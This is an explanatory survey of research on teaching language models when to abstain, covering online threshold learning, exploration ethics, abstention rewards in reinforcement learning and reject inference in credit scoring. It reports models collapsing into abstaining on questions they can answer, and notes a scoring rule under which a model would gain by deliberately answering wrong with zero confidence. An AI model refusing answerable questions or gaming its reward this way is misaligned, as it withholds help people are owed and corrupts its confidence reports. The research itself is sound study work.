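The √n rate occurs when there may be one good kind of case among many bad ones, and trying one kind reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 cases, with 100 copies each of 100 kinds, and at most one kind is good. A learner that tries every kind once makes about 100 mistakes, but one that skips a kind risks missing 100 good cases. Choosing the order does not help, because no kind looks more promising than another.

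The noise-free assumption is unrealistic for a language model, which gets some confident answers wrong and some doubtful ones right. Devale and colleagues find that without this assumption, regret grows either at roughly √n or in proportion to n, depending on the VC dimension of the class of rules. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for confidence thresholds, so their regret grows at roughly √n. A developer with a backlog should therefore still expect some regret from exploration, but the regret per case falls as the backlog grows.

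### Learning a threshold from user feedback

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) applies these ideas to language models. Its algorithm, ExAUL, learns a confidence threshold from feedback on the answers the model gives, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. ExAUL is designed to keep the selective risk near a target α chosen by the developer without abstaining more than necessary. Its guarantee does not require questions to come from a fixed distribution, and it holds even if an adversary chooses each question after studying the model's past decisions.

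The algorithm treats each threshold as an arm of a bandit, which is an action it can choose. In the experiments there were 1,000 thresholds, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. In each round, the language model writes an answer and a separate scoring method gives it a confidence score. ExAUL draws a threshold at random, favouring those that have done well, and releases the answer if the score is at or above the threshold. It then assigns losses as follows:

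| Result | Loss | Value for α = 0.2 and 30,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | λ / (1 + λ) | 0.994 |
| Abstention | (1 + λα) / (1 + λ) | 0.205 |

The parameter λ sets how much the risk target matters relative to coverage. Lee and colleagues set it to the square root of the number of rounds, which is about 173 here.

An ordinary bandit algorithm would learn only about the threshold it drew. ExAUL learns about every threshold that would have led to the same decision, a technique Lee and colleagues call feedback unlocking. Suppose the confidence score is 0.7 and ExAUL draws a threshold of 0.6. It releases the answer, and the user marks it wrong. Every threshold up to 0.7 would have released the same answer, so ExAUL assigns the loss to about 700 thresholds. If it had drawn 0.8 instead, it would have abstained and assigned the abstention loss to every threshold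 above 0.7. That loss is constant, so ExAUL would not have learned whether the answer was right.

ExAUL corrects for the missing rounds with a form of propensity weighting. It divides each loss by the total probability of the thresholds that would have made the same decision, plus a small constant γ. If thresholds up to 0.7 together have a 10% chance of selection, an observed loss on an answer with a score of 0.7 counts about nine times. With 30,000 rounds, γ is about 0.008, so no loss can count more than about 130 times. Adding γ makes the estimates slightly biased but much more stable. The algorithm then reduces each threshold's weight exponentially as its estimated loss increases.

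With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T rounds with H thresholds is at most

4√(T ln H) + (1 + √(T / ln H)) ln(2/δ)

The bound's main term has the same order as for an algorithm that learns the correct answer in every round. Without unlocking, the bound has an extra factor of √H, which is about 32 for 1,000 thresholds.

A low regret does not by itself guarantee few wrong answers, so Lee and colleagues prove a lemma that converts one into the other. They define the violation V as the number of wrong answers minus α times the number of answers. A threshold of 1 always abstains and has a violation of zero. The best threshold must do at least as well on the combined loss, and a learner with low regret does almost as well as the best threshold. The result is

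V ≤ (number of answers + (1 + λ) × regret) / λ

The selective risk can exceed its target by at most V divided by the number of answers. The excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, as long as the model does not end up abstaining on nearly everything.

The guarantee is loose for realistic numbers of rounds. With 30,000 rounds, 1,000 thresholds, 95% confidence and 70% coverage, it allows the selective risk to exceed the target by about 10.5 percentage points, so a target of 20% permits a risk of about 30.5%. Reducing the excess to one point would take more than three million rounds.

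The experiments came much closer to the target than the bound requires. The table shows the selective risk after 30,000 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The target was 20%.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | LLaMA 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never abstaining | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Bandit learner without unlocking | 24.6% | 34.4% |
| ExAUL | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| Learner that sees every correct answer | 16.6% | 17.2% |

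In tests of up to three million rounds, the bandit learner without unlocking needed far more rounds to control its risk. In a simulated conversation, one model asked questions about a changing series of texts and another graded the answers. After 15,000 rounds, ExAUL's risk fell to about 11%, just above its 10% target, compared with about 19% without abstention.

Lee and colleagues also tried the method on longer responses, treating each factual claim as a separate round. With a target of 30%, ExAUL reduced the share of false claims from 48% to 25%, but it kept only 32% of the claims. It removed so many partly because, for a large λ, its loss favours answering a group of questions only if the error rate in that group is below about α. A model could answer more questions and still have a selective risk of α, because correct answers to easier questions offset errors on harder ones. In the running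 example with a target of 20%, the model could answer all 700 questions that it currently answers, since its risk on them is 10%. But it gets 40% of the answered hard questions wrong, so the loss favours a threshold that excludes them as a group.

The average risk can also hide large differences between types of questions. In one test with GPT-5.4 and a target risk of 10%, the average rose from 7.0% to 13.8% when the share of questions from Natural Questions rose from one fifth to four fifths, with the rest coming from TriviaQA, an easier set. Across the mixtures, the risk was roughly 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA. A user who mostly asks hard questions may therefore get about twice the target share of wrong answers, even when the system as a whole meets its target.

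The method also depends on the confidence score. On Natural Questions, 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers tied for the highest score, and 14.8% of those were wrong. No threshold can separate tied answers, so for targets below 14.8%, ExAUL moved towards always abstaining. Its measured risk exceeded the target because it was averaged over the few answers the model gave while this happened.

These experiments used a language model to judge every answer. Its judgements matched human annotations about 92% of the time, and randomly flipping up to a tenth of them raised ExAUL's risk to at most 0.8 points above the target. Real users rate far fewer answers. If they rated 0.6% of them, as in the study of Google's coding assistant, collecting 30,000 ratings would require five million answers. Those ratings would also come only from users who chose to give them, and randomly flipping judgements does not reproduce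 this selection bias.

ExAUL explores because it draws its thresholds at random, but it sets no minimum rate of exploration. As the weight shifts to high thresholds, the model answers fewer low-confidence questions. This suits ExAUL's purpose of limiting wrong answers, but an evaluator who also wants to know the counterfactual score would have to add a random sample of withheld cases.

### When abstaining provides the feedback

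Exploration has different downsides when abstaining produces the label. Gangrade and colleagues study a small device that sends the inputs it declines to an accurate model in the cloud. To learn more, the device has to abstain more often, which adds delay and uses battery power but doesn't cause extra wrong answers.

The basic algorithm starts with a set of candidate rules for when to abstain and what to answer. It discards a rule as soon as a label shows that the rule would have made a mistake. If the remaining rules all agree on an input, the algorithm follows them. If they disagree, it abstains with probability p to obtain the label and otherwise gives one of the answers that the remaining rules propose. An error-prone rule therefore makes only about 1/p mistakes before a random abstention reveals a label that rules it out. Over T rounds, the algorithm makes at most about pT of these random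 abstentions.

A developer can choose p to trade mistakes against abstentions. Gangrade and colleagues prove that, over T inputs, this method can keep mistakes to about T^μ and excess abstentions to about T^(1−μ), for any μ between 0 and 1, and that no algorithm can improve on both rates. For a million inputs, ignoring constants, μ = 1/2 gives about 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 excess abstentions, while μ = 1/4 gives about 32 mistakes and 32,000 excess abstentions.

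They tested a refined version with 600 candidate rules on CIFAR-10 and on a gas-sensor dataset, where the device received readings from 8 sensors and abstaining gave it the output of a model that used all 16. Every rule made some mistakes, so they discarded only those whose observed error rate was too high. With p = 1/√T, the device abstained about as often as the most accurate rule, or less often. Its combinations of mistakes and abstentions came close to the best possible with every label known in advance. They still call purely random exploration "somewhat unsatisfying" and expect a method that takes the input into account to do better.

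Gangrade and colleagues say it is unclear what results for feedback received after answering imply for feedback received after abstaining, or vice versa. But a developer can sometimes choose which kind to collect. If the conversation ends when an assistant abstains, it can learn only from the questions it answers. If it instead passes a random share of its withheld questions to a human expert, it can learn from those, and the users who asked them also get better answers.

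### Who receives the explored answers

The strongest objection to exploration is ethical. A model abstains when its answer is estimated to be unreliable, and exploration deliberately gives some people those answers so that the system will work better for others later. The people who receive them usually haven't agreed to this and may not know it is happening. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that some exploring policies may be unacceptable to society, and say that criminal justice in particular needs a wider discussion of the ethics of random decisions.

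For factual questions, the obvious way to avoid the problem is to use shadow answers, which only an auditor sees. But if the developer has to prompt the model differently to get them, they may differ from the answers users would have received.

A developer can also explore only where a wrong answer does little harm. Suppose 200 of the 300 withheld questions are about films and sport, and the other 100 are about medicine. If exploration shows that the model would get 45% of the first group right, or 90 questions, the counterfactual score must be between 72% and 82%, depending on how many medical questions it would get right. This range is a third as wide as the original. But the questions still without feedback are the ones where errors matter most, and the results on films and sport don't justify letting the model answer medical questions.

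Capping the rate of exploration limits the risk to any one user. A large system can set a very low cap, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of explored answers and hardly at all on their share of traffic. If the model in the running example received a million questions and answered 1% of those it would normally withhold, it would give 3,000 explored answers, enough to estimate its counterfactual score with a standard error of about 0.3 points. About 1,800 of those answers would be wrong. A lower cap spreads the harm over more people, but the same precision still requires about as many wrong answers. A developer who can accept a standard error of 2.7 points should stop after 30 answers, however large the system is.

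Abstaining can also harm users, and the harm can fall on the same people repeatedly. If a greedy learner wrongly stops answering one group's questions, that group loses a useful service, and no feedback will reveal the mistake. A small amount of exploration protects the group from this, but exploration can also be unfair if one group receives most of the wrong answers. Bechavod and colleagues study learners that must keep their false positive rates nearly equal between two groups in every round. For an abstaining model, this means that when its answer would be wrong, it gives that answer about equally often in each group.

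Bechavod and colleagues find that the learner can meet the requirement with a tolerable increase in mistakes. Answering everybody during an initial period treats the groups equally, and the learner can use the results to rule out unfair policies later. The longer this period lasts, the more precisely the learner can enforce equality afterwards. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the learner can keep regret to about 1,000 if the gap between the groups is allowed to exceed the permitted one by about three percentage points. Reducing that excess to one point raises the regret to about 10,000. They prove that no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off, so a developer who wants exploration to treat groups more equally has to accept more mistakes overall.

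## Giving abstention a reward of its own

Exploration obtains missing outcomes but produces more wrong answers. A developer who trains a language model by reinforcement learning can instead set a reward for abstention in advance. The grader gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. Every attempt then has a reward, whether or not the model answered. If these rewards are enough for the model to learn when answering is better than abstaining, the developer doesn't need to estimate the scores hidden by abstention.

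### Chow's threshold

If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer when p is above λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's threshold, named after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. The threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 75% for λ = 3 and 91% for λ = 10. With λ = 0, a wrong answer isn't penalized, so the model should always answer. Ordinary training for accuracy has this effect, because it gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same reward.

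In the running example, the model's current policy earns 630 − 70 = 560 when λ = 1. Answering everything would earn 750 − 250 = 500, and answering only the easy questions would earn 540. The current policy is the best of the three because the model gets 60% of its answered hard questions right and would get only 40% of the withheld ones right. With λ = 3, it should stop answering hard questions altogether. But comparing the current policy with answering everything requires the model's accuracy on the withheld questions, which the log doesn't contain.

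Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer is not enough to make it abstain when it should. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told eleven then-leading models that the penalty was as high as 100 and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, although their error rates stayed above 10%. At a penalty of 100, a model with that error rate would have scored far higher by never answering.

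### Learning from groups of attempts

Most of the recent work trains models with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same question, often eight, and the grader gives each a reward r. Training then calculates each attempt's advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

It makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A further penalty, based on the KL divergence, discourages large departures from the model's original behaviour.

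Suppose two of eight attempts at a question are right, two are abstentions and four are wrong. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the average is −0.25, and the advantages are about 1.5 for a right answer, 0.3 for an abstention and −0.9 for a wrong answer. Training therefore encourages abstention on this question. If wrong answers and abstentions had the same reward, both would have an advantage of about −0.6, and training would discourage them equally. When λ = 1, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, which agrees with Chow's threshold of 50%.

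*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used these three rewards to train two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table gives Llama's results on CRAG's test questions when the model had access to retrieved documents.

| Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Binary reward (right or not) | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
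| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

The model trained with the ternary reward made half as many errors as the one trained with the binary reward, and gave only slightly fewer right answers. The binary model almost never abstains, so its 60.3% is roughly what the ternary model would have scored if it had answered every question. On that assumption, only about 4 of the 24 answers it withheld in every 100 questions would have been right. This is an estimate, because the two models were trained differently. On a set of questions that almost no method got right, the ternary model abstained 84.5% of the time.

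Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. A reward of −0.5 left 26.9% of answers wrong, and a reward of 0.5 reduced errors to 15.8% but raised abstentions to 33.7%. A reward of zero gave the best balance. However, they measured balance by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which also scores an abstention as zero.

Mohamadi and colleagues instead varied λ in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 0, it almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ = 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and errors fell below 2%.

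Higher penalties made training less stable. With λ = 10, abstention on the easier puzzles jumped to 97% around the 80th training step, then fell back to 10% by the 300th. With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

They found a milder version of the same trade-off in a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics. Raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. The model gave up about three right answers for every error it avoided, which is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. However, a developer has to choose λ before training. When they trained a single model to follow whatever penalty its prompt specified, its abstention rate varied by only 8 points, compared with 34 points across models trained separately.

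### What a reward of zero leaves out

Setting the reward for abstaining makes the value of that option known. The value of answering depends on p, and only answering provides evidence about p.

In GRPO, the other attempts at the same question can supply the missing evidence, but only while the model still answers some of the time. If it answers a question in 1% of attempts, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no answer. Every reward and advantage in such a group is 0, so the model learns nothing from it. The model may therefore keep abstaining even after it becomes able to answer the question during training, like the greedy learner that stops answering questions on a new topic.

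Mohamadi and colleagues provide some evidence that models can abstain on questions they are able to answer. When the puzzle model trained with λ = 1 abstained, they asked it again, allowing up to 64 attempts. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Nearly four in five of the abstentions that turned into answers were therefore right, well above the 50% at which answering earns a higher average reward than abstaining. The first attempts might have done worse if forced to answer, since a new attempt may follow a better line of reasoning. Even so, the model could solve many of these puzzles, and each abstention on them had earned the same 0 as an abstention on an impossible one.

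The opposite gap arises when a model never abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained IBM's Granite-3.3-2B on mathematics problems. The model initially abstained on 0.03% of them. After reinforcement learning alone, the rate was zero, because the model abstained too rarely for training to reinforce abstention.

### Probing before training, and during it

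An earlier approach avoids missing feedback by making the model answer every training question first. In R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, the developer tests the model on them, changes the reference answer to "I don't know" wherever the model doesn't know the answer, and fine-tunes the model on the result. Wei and colleagues tested a version in which the model attempted each question 256 times, and they relabelled a question only if every attempt was wrong.

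The labels describe the model as it was before fine-tuning. Training on them can also make the model abstain on questions well beyond the relabelled ones. Llama-3.1-8B solved 83% of a set of school mathematics problems before R-Tuning on CRAG, but abstained on 91% of them afterward. Wei and colleagues also rewarded abstention on the list of unknown questions during reinforcement learning. This made the ternary reward slightly less effective, which they attribute to the list going out of date as the model learned.

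In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) keep the list current by using the attempts that GRPO already generates. They first examined why a fixed ternary reward can make a model too cautious, sampling eight attempts per question and excluding groups that couldn't directly affect abstention, such as those with only one kind of response. Among the remaining groups, those with only errors and abstentions were the most common.

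In groups with no right answers, abstaining always scores better than answering, and lowering its reward doesn't help. Suppose seven attempts are wrong and one is an abstention. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the penalty, so the abstention has an advantage of √7, or about 2.6, for any λ above zero. Early in training, many such groups push the model towards abstaining before it has learned to find more right answers. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. In their runs with the smallest batches, the model quickly reached 100% abstention and stopped learning.

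KARL bases the reward for abstaining on whether any attempt in the group was right. If at least one was, it treats the question as answerable and gives abstentions −1. If none was, abstentions get 1. Wrong answers get −1 in both cases. In the first half of training, half of the questions use a plain accuracy reward instead, under which groups with no correct answer have no effect. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, without retrieved documents.

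| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

KARL gave 7.8 points more right answers than the ternary reward, but also 5.2 points more wrong ones. KARL is therefore better only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first, but their reliability score uses a different weighting.

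KARL also abandons Chow's threshold. A model that is right one time in ten has a 57% chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts, in which case KARL penalizes abstaining as heavily as an error. With four attempts the chance is 34%, so the number of attempts partly determines how often the model abstains. Reducing it from eight to four raised abstentions from 41% to 57%. KARL also needs the model to abstain sometimes during training. After a first stage that used only the accuracy reward, the model never abstained again.

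### How training can end in silence

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give a mathematical account of how a model can learn to abstain on nearly everything, including questions it can answer. Let σ(v) be the probability that the model answers, where σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) and training adjusts v. If the model would be right with probability q, its expected reward is σ(v) × m, where m = (1 + λ)q − λ is the average gain from answering. The reward pushes v with a force of

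σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × m

The KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model near its original behaviour, pulls v back towards its starting value v₀ with a force of

σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × β(v₀ − v)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Both contain the factor σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), which shrinks towards zero as the model stops answering. Suppose the model starts at v₀ = 2, where it answers 88% of the time. At v = 0, where it answers half the time, the pull is 0.5β. At v = −7, where it answers about once in 1,100 attempts, it is much further from its starting point, but the pull is only 0.008β. The reward that might teach it to answer again has weakened in the same way.

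This alone does not silence a model on questions it can answer. If each question had its own v, those with q above Chow's threshold would have a positive m, and training would keep pushing their v upwards. Che and colleagues prove that such a model would settle close to Chow's rule. Their collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering everything loses reward on average, which means that the model's average accuracy on the training questions is below Chow's threshold.
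- Abstaining is an action that the model chooses during training.
- Different questions share the mechanism that decides whether to answer, and this mechanism can respond only within a limited range, so a push against answering hard questions also affects easy ones.

Their main experiment used λ = 4.5, which gives a threshold of 82%. On about 80% of the training questions, the model was right 15% to 35% of the time, and on the other 20% it was right at least 90% of the time. An answer loses 3.1 on average at 25% accuracy and gains 0.7 at 95%. Since there are also about four times as many hard questions as easy ones, the hard ones push the shared mechanism down about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones push it up.

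A developer watching the average reward would see it improve as the model went from answering everything to abstaining on everything. Suppose that λ = 4 in the running example, so that the threshold is 80% and the counterfactual score of 75% is below it. Answering everything earns an average of −0.25 per question and abstaining on everything earns 0, but answering only the easy questions would earn 0.45.

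The first condition concerns the counterfactual score. Che and colleagues point out that a model's published results give only worst-case bounds on this score. In the running example, the bounds are 63% and 93%, which fall on either side of the 80% threshold, so they don't settle whether the condition is met. A developer can measure the score directly by making the model answer all the training questions before training begins.

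They also find a problem with GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When answers are so rare that each group contains at most one, a lone right answer has an advantage of √(G − 1) and a lone wrong one −√(G − 1), where G is the number of attempts. The size of λ then has no effect, and the model learns as if λ were 1. With λ = 4.5, training would encourage the model to answer questions it gets right between 50% and 82% of the time, even though those answers have a negative expected reward.

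### The collapse in real models

Che and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. Each response had to start with one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so they could read the exact probability that the model would answer. To avoid the problem with division, they used a training method that subtracts the average reward of the other attempts but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

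They then tested the model on 500 held-out questions that it could answer well. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had kept the knowledge. In a control, they removed only the reward signal from the hard training questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. By the end of the collapsed runs, the reward contributed nothing to the model's updates and the KL penalty contributed almost nothing.

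A single run with Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps and almost never answered for roughly 6,000 more before recovering. By the end, the median probability of answering was back at 1.0, though the average was only 0.65. The theory predicts that recovery is possible but may take extremely long. The smaller model did not recover within 8,000 steps.

These experiments show that a ternary reward can make a model abstain on questions it can answer, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers chose the training questions to meet the first condition, used models from only one family, and did not test refusals in free-form text, where a model can reason for several paragraphs before deciding whether to answer.

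### Answering everything in training

Their repair is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. With Y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

If the model is right with probability q, the part of the expected reward that depends on c is largest when c = q, so the model does best by reporting q. The derivative with respect to c is 2(q − c), which doesn't vanish just because confidence is low. At deployment, the system withholds answers whose confidence is below Chow's threshold, and it can use a different λ for different users without retraining the model.

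The weight α has to be above 1. With α = 0, a model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence earns 0.76 on average. It could earn 1 by deliberately answering wrong and reporting zero confidence. With α = 2, the honest attempt earns 1.56 and the deliberate error still earns 1.

This design also helps with the selection problem. Every training question produces an answer with a known outcome, so the confidence estimates don't depend on an easier subset of cases. The system still writes the answers it withholds, so after deployment the developer can have a random sample of them graded.

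With the same training questions, the 1.5B model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in a single run. For both models, a small linear function calculated confidence from the model's internal state. Che and colleagues did not test confidence that a model states in words.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared their method, Reinforced Hesitation, with one in which a model states its confidence and the system applies a threshold. On competition mathematics, the two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when they did, especially when the penalty was high. When training with abstention doesn't collapse, it can therefore beat training with confidence reports. A model's stated confidence may also be a poorer measure of its chance of being right than a function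 of its internal state.

### A separate model that selects answers

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-14B to test both ways of deciding when to answer. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the model itself chose between answering and abstaining. In the other approach, the original model answered every question, and a separately trained selector decided whether to release the answer.

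To train the selector, they collected four answers to each of 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and graded all 8,000. The selector was a copy of the original model with a small set of extra trained parameters. It learned to predict whether an answer was right, given only the question and the answer. They used 500 more questions to adjust its predictions so that, for example, answers it rated at 80% were right about 80% of the time. The training answers were unfiltered, so the selector learned from the kinds of answer it would later reject.

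They compared it with a filter that used the original model's estimate of whether its answer was right, adjusted on the same 500 questions. The table averages coverage over thresholds of 65% and 85%, which correspond to λ of about 1.9 and 5.7.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA errors among answers | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
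| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Original model's confidence filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Separate selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the confidence filter and made fewer errors. Most of the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where the filter released only two answers out of 2,000 and the selector released 21%. At 65% the two had similar coverage, but the selector reduced errors from 23% to 16%. Fitting a simple adjustment of the original confidence score to the same 8,000 graded answers gave no improvement, so the selector's advantage came from learning to distinguish good answers from bad ones, not from rescaling the old score.

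Reinforcement learning made the model much more selective than an instruction did. Terven and colleagues also tested three changes to the training design, such as comparing eight attempts instead of four, but found no consistent benefit across three runs. They point out one reason the penalty can be hard to learn. If every attempt in a group is an answer, raising the penalty lowers the rewards for right and wrong answers by the same amount under their scoring, and subtracting the average removes the change. The model can therefore learn about the penalty only from groups that mix answers with abstentions. Each reinforcement-learning run used only 504 training questions, so the results don't rule out larger gains from longer training.

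Neither approach worked on NQ-Open, a question set used only for testing. To earn more than a model that always abstains, a system must keep its error rate below 35% at the lower threshold and 15% at the higher one. The selector's error rates were 46% and 34%. It ranked NQ-Open answers better than the original score did, but its scores were calibrated on TriviaQA. Automatic grading overstated the error rates somewhat because it rejected valid answers worded differently from the reference. Correcting a sample of 150 grades left the TriviaQA result almost unchanged and still didn't show that the selector was better than always abstaining on NQ-Open.

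### Why TruthRL did not collapse

Che and colleagues think their theory is consistent with TruthRL's success. TruthRL set the penalty λ to 1, so GRPO's tendency to replace the chosen penalty with 1 made no difference. They also think TruthRL's training questions probably did not meet their first condition, because the model could consult retrieved documents.

Several experiments with λ = 1 allow a rough check. In the table, the accuracy when always answering comes from a version of the model that almost never abstained. For Jha and colleagues, whose MedMCQA questions come from medical entrance exams, this is the untrained model, and for the others it is a model trained with a binary reward. The last column uses the difference in right answers between that version and the ternary model to estimate how many withheld answers would have been right.

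| Model and test | Accuracy when always answering | Abstained after ternary training | Withheld answers that would have been right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA (Jha and colleagues) | 68% | 16% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with documents (Wei and colleagues) | 60% | 24% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NaturalQuestions (Gao and colleagues) | 56% | 54% | 40% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, MedMCQA (Jha and colleagues) | 47% | 78% | 41% |
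| Qwen2.5-7B, NaturalQuestions (Gao and colleagues) | 37% | 83% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG without documents (Wei and colleagues) | 35% | 66% | 16% |

The models whose accuracy was below the 50% threshold abstained much more, as the theory predicts. But a high abstention rate isn't evidence of collapse, because a model that follows Chow's rule perfectly would also abstain more when it knows less. Except in the first row, which rests on about 100 test questions, the withheld answers would have been right less than half the time on average, so abstaining on them earned more reward overall than answering would have. The last row also counts against a general collapse. Average accuracy was well below the threshold, but the model still got 25% of the questions right, and few of its abstentions seem to have hidden right answers.

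Reinforced Hesitation's puzzle results fit the theory more closely. The model that always answered got 84% right, just above the threshold for λ = 5 and below those for λ = 10 and 20. The λ = 10 model almost stopped answering before recovering, and the λ = 20 model never recovered. On competition mathematics, though, average accuracy was 89%, slightly below the 91% threshold for λ = 10, and the model abstained on only a third of the problems.

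A ternary reward therefore seems fairly safe when the model's average accuracy on its training questions is well above Chow's threshold, and riskier when a high λ or difficult questions bring it below the threshold. A developer can raise that average by adding easier questions, but Gao and colleagues found a limit to this. When they trained KARL on questions the model already got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% of them wrong.

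The averages in the table could still hide a group of questions that the model can answer well but has stopped answering. To detect this, Che and colleagues forced their model to answer held-out questions at several points during training. A developer using a ternary reward can do the same. If forced accuracy on the questions the model would otherwise abstain on is above Chow's threshold, the model is abstaining too much, even if its average reward is still rising.

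## Do corrections help once the missing outcomes are revealed?

Forcing a model to answer cases it would have declined reveals their outcomes, which researchers can also use to test a correction. They hide those outcomes, apply the correction to the remaining data, and compare the result with the truth. If the aim is a better model, they should also train one on every outcome, because the gap between it and a model trained only on the accepted cases is roughly the most a correction could improve the model.

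Data that reveal the missing outcomes are rare because someone has to accept cases they would normally decline. Many researchers simulate the decisions instead, as Chen, Li and Mao did with ten artificial loan officers. These researchers know the true outcomes, but they also choose why the simulated decision-makers decline cases, and that choice largely determines which correction works.

### Lenders with outcomes for risky applicants

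Credit scoring has the longest record of these tests. John Banasik and Jonathan Crook of the University of Edinburgh used data from a lender that had accepted nearly every applicant, so they could apply a stricter rule, hide the outcomes of those who failed it, and check each model against the repayment records of the whole group.

The corrections helped little. In 2001, Banasik, Crook and a colleague found that a Heckman-type model predicted default only slightly better than a model trained on accepted applicants alone. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, report that a 2004 study by Crook and Banasik found larger gains from reweighting when the lender accepted fewer applicants.

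Banasik and Crook (2005) returned to both kinds of correction in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*. Their work suggests that the gains are small partly because a logistic regression trained on accepted applicants needs no correction if outcomes are missing at random. They also explain that this assumption can fail when a lender manually overrides its scorecard to refuse an applicant because of a County Court Judgment, a British court order over an unpaid debt.

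Kozodoi and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test, using small loans that the German lender Monedo made in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applicants at random, without scoring them, and recorded how they repaid. Of these, 66% defaulted, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants it had accepted in the normal way. The data also include 18,047 refused applications but evidently leave out many others, since Monedo normally accepted only 20% to 40% of applicants.

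The researchers trained models on the accepted applicants, with and without corrections, and tested them on the random sample. The last column of the table shows what the default rate would be if the lender accepted only the 20% to 40% of applicants the model rated safest.

| Training method | AUROC | Default rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all refused applicants as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
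| Bivariate probit, a Heckman-type model | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Bias-aware self-learning extends the researchers' filtered self-learning method from 2019, and stops labelling when estimated performance no longer improves. It would have avoided about 18 defaults per 1,000 loans, compared with about 4 for reweighting. Most of its gain came from the filtering. Labelling more refused applicants made the training data more representative but added so many wrong labels that the model got worse.

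The smaller gains in the table could be chance. The study averages 100 trials, but they all resample the same 1,967 applicants, and a single model's AUROC on that many people has a standard error of about one point. Comparing two models on the same people reduces the error, but a gain of half a point is still weak evidence. The 1.8-point gain from bias-aware self-learning is more convincing, although the method's developers measured it themselves, on data from one lender.

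### Correcting the estimate instead of the model

Kozodoi and colleagues also asked whether a lender could predict a scorecard's performance on the random sample without seeing that sample's outcomes. The table shows the typical error of each prediction.

| Evaluation method | Error in AUROC | Error in default rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
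| Reweighting | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
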